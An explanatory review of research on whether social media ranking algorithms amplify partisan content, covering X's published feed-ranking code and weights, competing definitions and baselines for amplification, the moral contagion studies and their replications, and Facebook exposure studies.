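# Do Platform Algorithms Amplify Partisan Content? What Observational and Experimental Studies Measure and Why They Disagree

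## How feeds are ranked and what counts as amplification

A social media feed is the list of posts a user sees on opening a platform such as Facebook, TikTok or X (Twitter until July 2023). The simplest kind, the chronological feed, shows posts from the accounts the user follows, newest first. The large platforms now open by default on a ranked feed, in which software picks and orders posts for each user, mostly by how likely that user is to react to them. This is called engagement-based ranking, where "engagement" means any reaction the platform records, such as likes, replies, reposts, clicks and viewing time.

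Partisan posts, which favour or attack a political side, often draw strong reactions, so critics have long suspected that ranking shows them to more people. This extra exposure is called algorithmic amplification. Researchers have tried to measure it for over a decade, and their results appear to conflict, partly because they use the same term for different things.

### How X builds a feed

X is the usual example because it publishes code. It released much of its recommender in March 2023, updated that release in September 2025, and released a rewritten system in January 2026, which it has revised several times since. The details differ between versions, but the order of the steps has hardly changed.

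Each time a user opens the "For You" feed, the software gathers a pool of candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from accounts they don't. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes the 2023 pool as roughly 1,500 posts, about half of them from followed accounts. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the September 2025 code from the finished feed back to its inputs and put the pool at about 1,700 posts. The software finds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by modeling what the user, and people with similar habits, have reacted to before.

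A model then estimates how likely the user is to like each post in the pool, reply to it, repost it, mute its author and so on. The default model in the 2025 code made 15 such predictions. The August 2026 code has about sixty, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's AI-assisted walkthrough of the repository. The ranking model is now a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) that X's engineers adapted from the language model Grok-1, according to the notes in xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026).

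Next the software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

$$S = \sum_k w_k \, p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability of reaction $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight, which the platform chooses. In 2023 X gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. The weights it published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5.0 and kept the like at 0.5. Unwelcome reactions have negative weights. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a log of the code releases by an X user, Mick, lists −43.2 for "not interested" in August.

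Take two invented posts and only those last three terms. A holiday photo has a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.05% chance of "not interested", so it scores 0.050 + 0.050 − 0.022 = 0.078. An attack on a politician has a 4% chance of a like, 3% of a reply and 0.1% of "not interested", and scores 0.020 + 0.150 − 0.043 = 0.127. The attack ranks higher, although the model expects it to get fewer than half as many likes and twice as many complaints. (The weights multiply predictions and not counts. A claim went round that one report cancels 468 likes, because the weights are −234 and 0.5. JOPR points out that the formula contains no tally of reports or likes already received.)

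After summing, the system adjusts the scores and filters the posts. In the August 2026 code, a post from an account the user does not follow keeps 75% of its score, as does a reply or repost from an account the user follows. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5%, and a third keeps 43.75%. The system selects 50 posts, checks them against visibility rules, and shows 35. Posts from accounts the user follows skip 26 of these checks. The system inserts advertisements last and may reorder ordinary posts to fit around them.

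No term in the scoring formula refers to politics. The 2025 code could use Grok to label each post left, right or neutral, but Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, score adjustment or model input that used the label. So if partisan posts rise in the feed, the most likely reason is that the model predicts they will get more replies or longer viewing time.

Nobody can tell from the code how far these posts will rise. In the 2025 release, all 30 weights were set to a default of 0.0, and the ranking models were missing. The August 2026 release supplied weights, but the predictions still depend on each user's history and on what people posted that day. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs exactly the code it publishes, and Mick notes that at least one switch affecting the scores is absent from the public code.

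X also keeps changing its ranker, so any estimate of amplification there applies to only one version, and most published estimates apply to versions that no longer run. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* that X began to favour posts from mutual follows in July 2026. By JOPR's reading, the change raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts between people who follow each other. If the holiday photo above came from such a friend, its score would rise from 0.078 to 0.228 and overtake the attack. That same month X fixed a fault that, according to MediaPost's *X* (2026), may have helped fill main feeds with accounts that users did not follow. By December the like weight was 0.708 and the "not interested" weight had reached −55.72.

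### Three quantities under one name

Someone who says that "the algorithm promotes partisan content" may have any of these in mind:

| Quantity | Question | Studies that address it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Association between content and spread | Do partisan posts collect more reposts or views than other posts? | Correlational studies of posts and their engagement counts |
| (b) Effect of ranking on exposure | Would the same user see fewer partisan posts in a different feed? | Side-by-side comparisons of one user's feeds; audits with automated accounts; experiments that change the ranking |
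| (c) Effect of exposure on attitudes | Does a user who sees more partisan posts come to dislike the other side more? | Experiments that assign users to different feeds and survey them afterwards |

Platform logs and browsing records show what people saw and how they reached it, which helps researchers separate content that users sought out from content that was recommended to them. These records do not show what the same people would have seen under a different ranking.

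A large association does not imply a large ranking effect. The main reason, given by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, is that emotional posts may get more engagement simply because people chose to follow accounts that write them. Li and Gao also note that any record of spread on a ranked platform already reflects the ranking, since a post shown to more people has more chances to be reposted. Researchers therefore cannot use engagement counts alone to separate what readers wanted to share from what the platform showed them.

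Showing that exposure changes attitudes also requires separate evidence, because a user may scroll past the extra posts or may already hold the view they express. An experiment could therefore find a big change in the feed and no change in users' attitudes.

### The formula and the choice of comparison feed

For the effect of ranking on exposure, a simple measure compares two shares:

$$\text{amplification} = \frac{\text{share in ranked feed} - \text{share in comparison feed}}{\text{share in comparison feed}}$$

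Suppose that 25 of every 100 posts in a user's ranked feed are partisan. (The numbers here are invented.) The result then depends on the feed in the denominator:

| Comparison feed | Partisan posts per 100 | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed of followed accounts | 20 | (25 − 20) / 20 = +25% |
| Random sample of all posts on the platform | 10 | (25 − 10) / 10 = +150% |
| Posts the user says they want to see | 25 | (25 − 25) / 25 = 0 |

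All three figures describe the same ranked feed and are calculated correctly, so one researcher could report strong amplification and another none without either making an error.

The platform-wide sample is the baseline for measuring how a user's feed differs from what people post. However, using it to measure the effect of ranking also counts the effect of whom the user chose to follow. Someone who follows fifty politicians will have a partisan feed however the posts are ordered. In the example, following alone doubles the partisan share from 10% to 20%, and ranking multiplies it by a further 1.25, to 25%. Together they increase the share by a factor of 2.5, which appears as +150%.

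Most audits use the chronological feed because it holds the choice of accounts fixed. It is not neutral either, because an account that posts forty times a day fills more of it than one that posts twice. As Milli and colleagues argue, finding amplification relative to this feed does not show that the ranker overrides what users want. People may prefer the more heated posts from the accounts they follow but have no setting that lets them say so. The last comparison therefore uses a feed of posts users say they want, which the same researchers built from survey answers.

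Even with the chronological baseline, amplification of +25% can have different causes. Suppose half of the ranked feed comes from followed accounts, with 20 partisan posts per 100, as in the chronological feed, and half comes from strangers (accounts the user doesn't follow), with 30 per 100. The average is then 25 per 100, and all of the amplification comes from adding strangers, none from reordering posts by followed accounts. If the platform later cut strangers to a fifth of the feed, the partisan share would fall to 22 per 100 and amplification to +10%, with no change in how the platform treats any individual post. Changes like those X made in July 2026 could plausibly have this kind of effect.

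Percentages can also mislead about scale. In the example, +25% means five extra posts in a hundred. For a rarer kind of content, +100% could mean one extra post in a thousand. The formula also leaves out how many posts a user reads. If 20% of posts are partisan in both feeds, a user who reads 100 posts in the chronological feed and 130 in the ranked one sees six more partisan posts in the ranked feed, but amplification is zero.

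### Deciding which posts are partisan

People or software must classify the posts before any share in the formula can be calculated. Studies do this in four main ways, and the results are not interchangeable.

Researchers who use a source list classify the account or the linked website and give the post the same label. This takes little effort and works as soon as a post appears. Li and Gao, who study misinformation rather than partisanship, label tweets by the credibility of the linked sites because no verdict on a new claim exists yet. However, this method counts everything a party posts as partisan, even a recipe video, and misses angry partisan replies from unlisted accounts.

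Dictionary methods count words from a fixed list. Anyone can rerun them on millions of posts and get the same result. But they score a word such as "disgrace" the same in a post about a minister as in one about a referee, and they don't detect sarcasm.

Milli and colleagues asked participants to place each political tweet on a scale from −2 (far left) to +2 (far right), and measured its partisanship as the distance from zero. Readers understand images and in-jokes, but their own politics affects their ratings. The researchers therefore also asked the same questions of GPT-4, a language model that was given only the text and has biases of its own. The two sets of labels led to qualitatively similar results, which are somewhat more credible because the labels have different weaknesses.

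Language models now do much of this labeling, and careful studies check their labels. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) used a vote among three models to label each video. The models' agreement was fairly good on stance (0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and lower on whether the video was relevant (0.56). For the main analysis, the researchers took each video's stance from its account, which they had already classified by hand. The models' stance labels matched the account's side in 93.1% of the clear cases.

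The effect of labelling errors on measured amplification depends on the type of error. If a method misses one partisan post in five in both feeds, the counts above fall from 25 and 20 to 20 and 16, and amplification is still +25%. If it wrongly flags one non-partisan post in ten, the counts rise to 32.5 and 28, and amplification shrinks to +16%. Errors that correlate with the ranking do the most damage. A labeller that mistakes any angry post for a partisan one will find partisan amplification wherever the algorithm ranks angry posts higher, even if those posts are about football.

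### Statistical terms

Selection bias arises because users choose whom to follow, which feed to use and whether to join a study. Suppose people who are tired of politics tend to switch to the chronological feed. Users of the ranked feed will then look more partisan on average, even if ranking affects no one.

Confounding occurs when a third factor that affects the outcome is correlated with the supposed cause. For example, Ibrahim and Girmay tested whether TikTok suppresses one side of contested topics, using hourly view counts (relative to followers) for 2,753 videos from 67 accounts. Pooling all 556,946 readings gave a gap in reach with $p < 10^{-140}$, where $p$ is the probability of a gap at least that large if there were no real difference. But the side that looked suppressed had larger accounts and, on Israel and Palestine, posted mostly in Arabic. The pooled analysis also wrongly treated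 successive readings of one video as independent evidence. When the researchers compared accounts instead, the gap disappeared. With so few accounts, they could rule out moderate or large suppression but not a small effect.

Randomly assigning users to feeds addresses selection and confounding. If half of 10,000 users are randomly assigned a chronological feed, the two halves will be similar in age, politics and temperament, so the feed caused any later difference larger than chance would produce. Twitter had such a comparison group of randomly selected users whom it kept on the chronological feed.

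Participants do not always keep using the feed they are randomly assigned. The intention-to-treat effect compares the groups as assigned, including the people who switched. Suppose an experimenter assigns 1,000 people to the chronological feed and 600 keep using it. Those 600 see five fewer partisan posts per 100, while the other 400 return to the ranked feed and see no change. The intention-to-treat effect is three fewer partisan posts per 100. This understates the chronological feed's effect on the people who kept using it, but dropping the other 400 would reintroduce selection bias, because the people who stayed are not a random sample.

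Researchers usually report effects on attitudes in standard deviation (SD) units, dividing the effect by the outcome's SD so that readers can compare results from a 100-point scale with results from a five-point one. If the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other has an SD of 25 points, and a new feed narrows the gap by 2.5 points, the effect is 0.1 SD. In a more uniform sample with an SD of 12.5 points, the same change would be 0.2 SD.

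## Do partisan and emotional posts spread further? The correlational studies and their replications

Most of the evidence on what spreads comes from studies that count certain words in posts and check whether posts with more of them get more reposts. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) reported that tweets get more reposts when they contain words that are both moral and emotional, such as "hate". They called this effect "moral contagion", and it has been scrutinized far more than the other findings of this kind.

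### The original finding

The researchers collected 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, and counted words using two existing dictionaries, one moral and one emotional. Of the dictionary words, 329 appear only in the moral one (such as "duty"), 819 appear only in the emotional one (such as "fear"), and 159, the moral-emotional words, appear in both.

Most of the tweets went nowhere. Depending on the topic, only 23% to 30% got even one repost. Ordinary regression handles such lopsided counts badly, so Brady and colleagues used negative binomial regression, which allows the variance to be much larger than the mean:

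$$\ln \mu = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots$$

Here $\mu$ is the expected number of reposts and $x_1$ is the number of moral-emotional words in the tweet. The other terms are the counts of purely moral and purely emotional words, plus controls for the author's follower count and verified status and for whether the tweet has a link, photo or video. Because the left side is a logarithm, each extra moral-emotional word multiplies $\mu$ by $e^{\beta_1}$, which is called the incidence rate ratio. A ratio of 1 means no association, and 1.20 means 20% more expected reposts for each additional word.

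With controls, the ratios were 1.19 for gun control, 1.17 for same-sex marriage and 1.24 for climate change, averaging about 1.20. At that ratio, a tweet that would otherwise get 5 reposts gets 6 with one such word and 7.2 with two. A more typical tweet goes from an expected 0.5 reposts to 0.6 with one such word, which is one extra repost for every ten tweets.

Purely moral words had almost no association with reposts (0.98, 0.99 and 1.04). Purely emotional words had none for gun control and a modest one for the other two topics. Negative moral-emotional words went with more reposts for climate change (1.31) but fewer for same-sex marriage (0.87), so it would be wrong to summarize the results as "anger spreads". Positive moral-emotional words had a ratio of 1.92 for same-sex marriage, where many of the tweets were celebrating. *Negativity Spreads More than Positivity on Twitter* compared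 tweets about same-sex marriage with tweets about the unrest in Ferguson, Missouri, and reached the conclusion in its title. It scored all emotional language with other software, so the two results don't contradict each other directly, but they show how much the findings depend on the word list.

The association was also stronger among people on the author's own political side, by 20% for gun control and 34% for climate change. For same-sex marriage, the estimate was too uncertain to tell whether the two sides differed.

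### The letters X, Y and Z

Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, began by refitting the model to the original data. With controls they got the same three ratios. Without controls the ratios moved to 1.36 for gun control, 1.08 for same-sex marriage (no longer statistically significant) and 1.15 for climate change. (The 2017 paper had reported that leaving out the controls made almost no difference.)

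They then applied the same method to six new sets of tweets. They also tried a deliberately silly predictor, the number of times the letters X, Y and Z appear in a tweet. These are the ratios without controls for the author or for attached links and media:

| Tweets about | Number of tweets | Ratio per moral-emotional word | Ratio per X, Y or Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 172,697 | 1.15 | 1.08 |
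| #MeToo | 151,035 | 0.91 | 1.13 |
| The Mueller report | 39,068 | 1.28 | 1.12 |
| 2016 US election | 8,233 | 1.02 (n.s.) | 1.01 |
| Brexit referendum result | 5,660 | 0.89 (n.s.) | 1.00 (n.s.) |
| Women's March | 3,778 | 1.01 (n.s.) | 0.89 |

("n.s." means not statistically distinguishable from 1.)

Moral-emotional words predicted more reposts in two of the six sets and fewer in the #MeToo tweets. Only the COVID-19 and Mueller sets included the information needed for the original controls. Adding these controls cut the COVID-19 ratio from 1.15 to 1.01 but left the Mueller ratio almost unchanged, at 1.27.

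Some of these failures are more damaging than others. The Women's March set is so small that its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.77 to 1.38, which includes the original 1.20. The election set contains only tweets with more than 1,000 reposts, so it can't show what separates a tweet that spreads from one that doesn't. The #MeToo result and the COVID-19 result with controls are harder to dismiss. The #MeToo set is large, and its interval is narrow (0.88 to 0.95).

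Higher counts of the letters X, Y and Z predicted more reposts in four of the six datasets. Burton and colleagues compared the models using the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalizes extra variables. The letter-count model fit better than the moral-emotional word model in five of the six datasets, and in two it fit better than the full model with all three kinds of words.

The letter X has no plausible effect on sharing, yet the letter model found a significant ratio for it. A likely explanation is length, since a longer tweet contains more of every letter and may also have more in it worth sharing. The letter model doesn't control for length, but neither does the original moral contagion model, and longer tweets also have room for more moral-emotional words. The test therefore shows that a significant ratio in a large set of tweets is weak evidence for moral contagion,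 though it doesn't show that moral contagion is false.

### Why the ratios are unstable

A few viral posts can determine the result. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 hypothetical tweets contain a moral-emotional word, and that tweets with and without such a word both average one repost. The ratio of the first group's average to the second's is then 1.0. Now suppose one tweet goes viral and gains 500 extra reposts. If it contains a moral-emotional word, its group's average rises to 1.5 and so does the ratio, which is a large positive effect. If it doesn't, the other group's average rises to 1.06 and the ratio falls to 0.95, which is a small negative effect.

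As Burton and colleagues point out, a count of 100,000 where the median is zero is normal in data on tweets, and arguably it is what a study of virality should explain. In a laboratory study of reaction times, researchers can drop a response ten times slower than the average because the participant probably looked away, but that reason doesn't apply to a viral tweet.

Choosing controls is also difficult. Stieglitz and Dang-Xuan's 2013 study of emotion on Twitter controlled for hashtags, links, follower counts and how often the author posted. Ferrara and Yang's 2015 study excluded every tweet with a link, photo or video, while the 2017 moral contagion paper kept such tweets and controlled for the attachments. Each choice is defensible, and none is obviously right. For example, popular accounts get more reposts whatever they write, which is a reason to control for follower count. But if an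 account became popular by writing moral-emotional tweets, that control removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

One response is to run every reasonable version of the analysis and look at all the answers, which is called specification curve analysis. Burton and colleagues did this for their three largest sets. They kept all tweets or removed the top 10, 100 or 1,000 by reposts, and they varied which of eight controls they included (three of them were not available for #MeToo). This gave about 40 versions for each predictor in the COVID-19 and Mueller sets and 28 for #MeToo. Converted to ratios, the median results were:

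| Tweets about | Moral-emotional words | X, Y and Z |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| #MeToo | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| The Mueller report | 1.11 | 1.05 |

For the Mueller tweets, the coefficients for moral-emotional words had a median of 0.10 and an SD of 0.13 across versions of the analysis, so the analyst's choices moved the estimate by more than its typical size. The letter results varied less. However, a median across versions gives poor versions as much weight as good ones, so it doesn't estimate anything in particular. Someone who thinks that removing the 1,000 most shared tweets defeats the purpose of the study can reasonably ignore a quarter of the versions.

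The word list is another weak point. Burton and colleagues tested how well such lists predict whether human readers see moral content in a tweet, on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. The lists scored 83.2% on #MeToo tweets and 51.7% on a set containing hate speech.

### The larger replication

The response appeared as a preprint in 2021 and in final form as Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*. The first of its two parts is a preregistered replication, with the analysis plan fixed in advance, on 849,266 new messages. The replication found a ratio of 1.15. The topics in the preprint were the Kavanaugh hearings, the border wall dispute, the ban on transgender troops, the death of George Floyd, and masks, according to Hendrix (2021), *Psychologists observe moral contagion on Facebook & Twitter*.

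The second part is a meta-analysis of 27 studies from five laboratories, covering 4.8 million messages. The university's page for the paper gives a pooled ratio of 1.12, with a 95% interval from 1.06 to 1.19. FORRT's *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists 1.13 (1.06 to 1.20), the figure in the abstract. By either estimate, the original 20% was too high, and 12% or 13% is a better guess for the average study.

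The results vary a lot around this average. With 4.8 million messages, sampling error alone would probably give a much narrower interval, so the results must differ between studies. An interval from 1.06 to 1.19 corresponds to a standard error of about 0.03 on the log scale. As a rough estimate, if the 27 studies have similar weights, their results have an SD of about $0.03 \times \sqrt{27} \approx 0.15$, which would put most single studies between 0.8 and 1.5. Some of this scatter is noise from small studies, but the #MeToo ratio of 0.91 and the Mueller ratio of 1.28 both fit easily inside that range. A new study that found a negative association would not be very surprising.

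This answers part of the objection. With this much data, it is hard to argue that the 2017 result was a fluke of three topics or one analysis. The researchers also found the pattern when they used GPT-3.5 instead of the dictionaries to label the messages, so the 159 words are not solely responsible for it.

But Burton and colleagues had also argued that this kind of correlation is weak evidence of cause, and more data of the same kind can't fix that. If some third factor raises both moral-emotional wording and reposts, it will do so in every study, and pooling them will give a precise estimate of the correlation, not of the wording's effect. Preregistration stops researchers from picking the version of the analysis they like best, but it doesn't show which version is right. A pooled estimate for the letters X, Y and Z would also come out above 1, since their ratios in the three largest of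 the six datasets were 1.08, 1.13 and 1.12.

In a 2025 note on work in progress, *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, Cheng, Rice and colleagues reanalyzed all nine earlier datasets (the original three and the six from 2021), using a language model to label moral content. They found a significant positive association in seven. Some of the ratios are very large, such as 3.35 for COVID-19 and 3.73 for gun control, and the ratio for #MeToo rises from 0.91 to 1.92.

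These ratios are not comparable with the earlier ones because they describe moral content, with emotional and moral-emotional language as separate controls, whereas 1.15 and 0.91 are ratios per moral-emotional word. The dictionary column in the note also appears to mix two measures. Most of its figures for the newer sets match the published ratios for moral-emotional words, while its figures for the original three match those for purely moral words. The language model was only slightly better than the dictionaries at recognizing moral tweets (72% accuracy against 68% to 70%), so it is hard to attribute a threefold effect to better measurement alone. Still, seven of nine is some evidence for the basic pattern.

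### Differences between topics and users

If the association varies this much, the useful question is when it appears. Li, Wang and Cao (2025), in *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, tried to answer it with 189,872 posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. They grouped 105 news events into three topics and measured moral-emotional words per 100 characters, which deals with the length problem more directly than a raw count. (It also means that their ratios have a different unit from the American ones.)

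The ratio was 1.337 for misconduct by frontline officials such as police officers, 1.037 for disputes over education policy, and 0.844 for gender-based violence, where the words were associated with fewer reposts. The researchers' explanation is that people share moral outrage more when they can blame a problem on an individual than when the cause is a system.

That may be right, but the study did not measure whom readers blamed, and the three topics differ in many other ways, including censorship. Li and colleagues note that China's moderation rules are more likely to hold back posts about systemic problems, which could produce the same pattern without any difference in what readers want to share.

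The results also varied by author. In the posts about officials, unverified users got many more reposts when they used moral-emotional language, while verified accounts got no visible benefit. The education result depended on a few very busy accounts, one of which had posted 380 times. Among authors who posted only once, the ratio was about 0.97.

### Posts about the other side

Moral-emotional words are not specifically partisan. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, studied partisanship directly in 2.7 million Facebook posts and tweets by US news outlets and members of Congress. They counted words that refer to each party: the names of famous politicians and of all members of Congress, and labels such as "leftist" or "right-wing". For a Republican senator, "Biden" is an out-group word and "Trump" an in-group word.

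On average, each out-group word went with 67% more shares. In-group words had no clear association overall (5%, not significant). Moral-emotional words came in at 10%, close to the estimate from the later meta-analysis, and negative words at 14%. The ratios per out-group word varied by account and platform:

| Accounts | Twitter | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal news media | 1.46 | 1.57 |
| Conservative news media | 1.29 | 1.35 |
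| Democrats in Congress | 2.13 | 1.58 |
| Republicans in Congress | 2.80 | 1.65 |

All eight figures point the same way. So did the ratios for moral-emotional words in the same eight sets of posts, but those were much smaller, at roughly 1.05 to 1.17. The method is less exposed to viral posts than the one in the 2017 paper. Rathje and colleagues fitted an ordinary regression to the logarithm of the share count, and on a log scale a post with 100,000 shares is not so far from one with 1,000. (The paper often describes the 67% as an increase in the odds of a share, but the model predicts the number of shares.)

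Fame probably accounts for some of the effect, but not all of it. Some of the words name famous people, and posts that mention a president get attention. For Democrats in those years, the president was in the out-group. The 100 best-known politicians had a ratio of 1.82, compared with only 1.43 for the full list of members of Congress. But Republicans show the effect too, and party labels alone gave an even larger ratio, 1.91.

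A bigger problem is the word "animosity" in the title, because the dictionaries detect only whether a post mentions the other side, not whether it is hostile. One of the most shared liberal posts simply announced that the House had impeached Trump. The evidence for hostility comes from Facebook's reaction buttons. Each out-group word was associated with about twice as many "angry" reactions (a ratio of 2.19), while in-group words were associated with more "love" reactions (1.57). This is decent evidence that the posts made readers angry, but readers can click "angry" because of the news itself, even when the post isn't hostile.

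*Social identity correlates of social media engagement* (Kyrychenko, Brik and colleagues, 2024) examined 1.6 million posts from Ukrainian news pages on Facebook and Twitter. It found the same pattern before the Russian invasion of 2022: out-group mentions generally predicted engagement better than negative, positive or moral-emotional language did. After the invasion, the association between group mentions and engagement weakened.

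Falkenberg, Zollo and colleagues (2023) got what looks like the opposite result in *Affective and interactional polarization align across countries*. They used all 375 million public tweets from one day in September 2022 and picked out political conversations in Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain, Turkey, the UK and the US. In all nine countries, tweets that mentioned an account on the other political side were more toxic than tweets that mentioned an ally. The tweets that mentioned the other side also got fewer likes, although the difference was not significant in Canada.

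The two results can both be true. Rathje and colleagues studied politicians and news outlets talking about opponents to their own followers. Falkenberg and colleagues studied politically active users, most of them not politicians, who tagged an opponent's account. They counted likes ten minutes after posting, not shares. Many such tweets are presumably replies. Twitter has traditionally shown replies mainly to people who follow both accounts, and few people follow both a partisan and the politician they are insulting. The hostile tweets may have got fewer likes because fewer people saw them.

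### Why a repost count cannot isolate ranking

That last problem affects every study in this section. A repost count is a product of two things:

$$\text{reposts} = \text{views} \times \text{reposts per view}$$

Suppose posts with a certain kind of wording get 20% more reposts. They might get the same number of views, with viewers 20% more likely to share them, or 20% more views, with viewers no more likely to share them. Or they might get 50% more views, with viewers 20% less likely to share them, since 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. The repost count is the same in all three cases, and none of the word-count studies had data on views, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

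A post's views depend partly on who follows its author. If two accounts each have 10,000 followers, but one writes angry posts and has attracted people who enjoy them, that account's posts will get more reposts. Controlling for follower count won't account for the difference, because the counts are equal. The same angry post might get no more reposts than a neutral one if it were shown to the other account's followers.

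Views also depend on ranking, which depends on predicted reposts. Suppose a platform first shows two posts to 1,000 people each, and the plain one gets 10 reposts (1%) while the heated one gets 11 (1.1%). If the ranker then gives the heated post 10% more views because of its higher repost rate, its count rises to 12.1, so a 10% difference in repost rate becomes a 21% difference in reposts. An outsider who sees only the repost counts can't tell how much of that difference came from readers' choices.

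The theory of moral contagion doesn't separate these causes either. *Motivation, Attention, and Visual Platform Design* (2026), which extends the theory to TikTok and Instagram, attributes the rapid spread of moral language to the rewards of moral signalling combined with algorithmic amplification. Rathje and colleagues write that "social media amplifies out-group animosity", but a few paragraphs later they acknowledge that the contribution of the platforms' algorithms is unclear, which is the conclusion their data support.

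The original correlation may have owed little to ranking. The sample tweets in the 2017 paper refer to the San Bernardino shooting and the Paris climate talks, both in late 2015, and Twitter only began to rank its main feed in February 2016. If the other tweets date from the same months, most of the association arose on a feed that was still largely chronological. The preregistered replication covers topics from 2018 to 2020, when ranking was well established, and its ratio is slightly smaller than in the original study. Too much else changed between the two periods for this to rule out an effect of ranking, but it suggests that the correlation can exist without one.

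Randomized headline tests come closer to isolating readers' preferences. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) used 22,743 experiments in which the website Upworthy randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story. Negative words increased clicks even though neither follow networks nor a personalized ranker decided who saw which headline. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* (Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 43,932 headlines and found that words about group identity add to the effect of negative words. Readers' preferences therefore explain part of the association, although these tests measured private clicks rather than public reposts.

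Another approach is to record views. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), an experiment on X, logged which posts participants saw before it altered any feeds. Participants in this sample reposted 0.677% of the political posts they saw and 0.484% of the other posts. They were no more likely to repost or like posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes than other political posts. The repost rate was 0.662% against 0.674%, and the like rate was 4.6% against 5.23%.

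Even these rates are affected by ranking, because X had already selected which users would see each post. Measuring the ranker's effect requires comparing two feeds for the same user, as Milli and colleagues did.

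## What platform logs and browsing records show about chosen exposure

Platform logs and browsing records include the view counts that the word-count studies lacked, so researchers have used them to separate the exposure users chose from the exposure ranking added. Most of this work measures how much news from the other political side ("cross-cutting" news) is lost before it reaches the reader. This doesn't directly measure how much partisan news readers see, because a feed can replace opposing articles with nonpolitical posts.

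### Three steps on Facebook

The best-known study is *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (2015), by Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, who then worked for Facebook. It covered 10.1 million US users who stated a political affiliation in their profiles, and 226,000 links to news about politics and public affairs from the six months after July 2014. The researchers measured each link's leaning as the average affiliation of the people who shared it.

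They then worked out what share of this news was cross-cutting at each step. These are the figures from the company's summary, *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook* (2015):

| News links | Liberals | Conservatives | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by random users | 45% | 40% | |
| Shared by the user's friends | 23% | 34% | 29.5% |
| Shown in the user's feed | 22% | 33% | 28.5% |
| Clicked by the user | 20% | 29% | 24.9% |

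(The journal article has 24% and 35% in the second row.)

People's choice of friends reduces their exposure to opposing political news the most. The feed then removes one percentage point, and clicking removes 3.6. Users saw only 903 million of the 3.8 billion links their friends had shared with them, so ranking and how far people scrolled together removed about three quarters of the news without changing its political mix much.

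The paper concluded that individual choice limits cross-cutting exposure more than the algorithm does, but for liberals the algorithm had the larger effect. Compared with a link from the user's own side, a cross-cutting link was 5% less likely to reach conservatives' feeds and 8% less likely to reach liberals' feeds. Once it appeared, conservatives were 17% less likely to click on it and liberals 6% less likely.

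The click figures also adjust for a link's position, because people click less on links further down. This is a sensible way to isolate preference, but if the ranker puts opposing links lower, the clicks those links lose count toward neither the effect of ranking nor the effect of choice.

The sample is also unusual. Facebook put the share of US users who state an affiliation at 9%. A follow-up note, *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015), puts it at 25% of active US adults. The note's breakdown starts at 105 days of logins, so the 25% probably covers only frequent users. Men were more likely than women to state an affiliation (30.6% against 21.9%). Within the sample, people with weaker affiliations had more cross-cutting news at every step, so the average user probably saw more of it than the table suggests. It is harder to guess whether ranking also removed less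 of it for such users.

In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023), Messing concedes that the 2015 claim comparing "choice" with "algorithm" ignored the software that recommends friends, which may have shaped the second row of the table. Clicks also don't measure exposure, since someone who scrolls past an opposing headline has still seen it. Only the second and third rows show how ranking affects exposure, and they differed by about one percentage point in 2014.

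### Web domains and individual links

A much larger study of the 2020 election, *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023), seemed to find a bigger role for ranking. According to Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, it covered 208 million US adults. Facebook estimated their ideology, so the sample didn't depend on people declaring it. The researchers tracked 640,000 political news links from 35,000 web domains between September 2020 and February 2021. (Such links were only 3.9% of what users saw.)

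They measured segregation with an index developed by the economists Gentzkow and Shapiro:

$$S = \sum_i \frac{C_i}{C}\cdot\frac{C_i}{C_i+L_i} \;-\; \sum_i \frac{L_i}{L}\cdot\frac{C_i}{C_i+L_i}$$

Here $C_i$ and $L_i$ are the numbers of conservatives and liberals who saw item $i$, and $C$ and $L$ are their totals over all items. The first sum is the conservative share of the audience for the average item a conservative sees, and the second is the conservative share for the average item a liberal sees. $S$ ranges from 0, when both sides see the same things, to 1, when they see nothing in common. For domains that appeared in feeds, the index was about 0.35.

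Far more domains and stories on Facebook had almost wholly conservative audiences than almost wholly liberal ones, and 97% of the items labelled as misinformation came from the right, according to Northeastern University's *Democrats and Republicans consume very different news content on Facebook, researcher says*. Posts from pages and groups were more politically segregated than posts from friends, which makes sense because people choose political pages for their politics and usually choose friends for other reasons.

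The researchers also reported that the index was higher for what the feed showed users than for what they could have seen, which would mean that ranking increases segregation. This increase is clear only when the "items" in the formula are domains. When they are individual links, the index is much higher throughout and ranking makes no visible difference overall.

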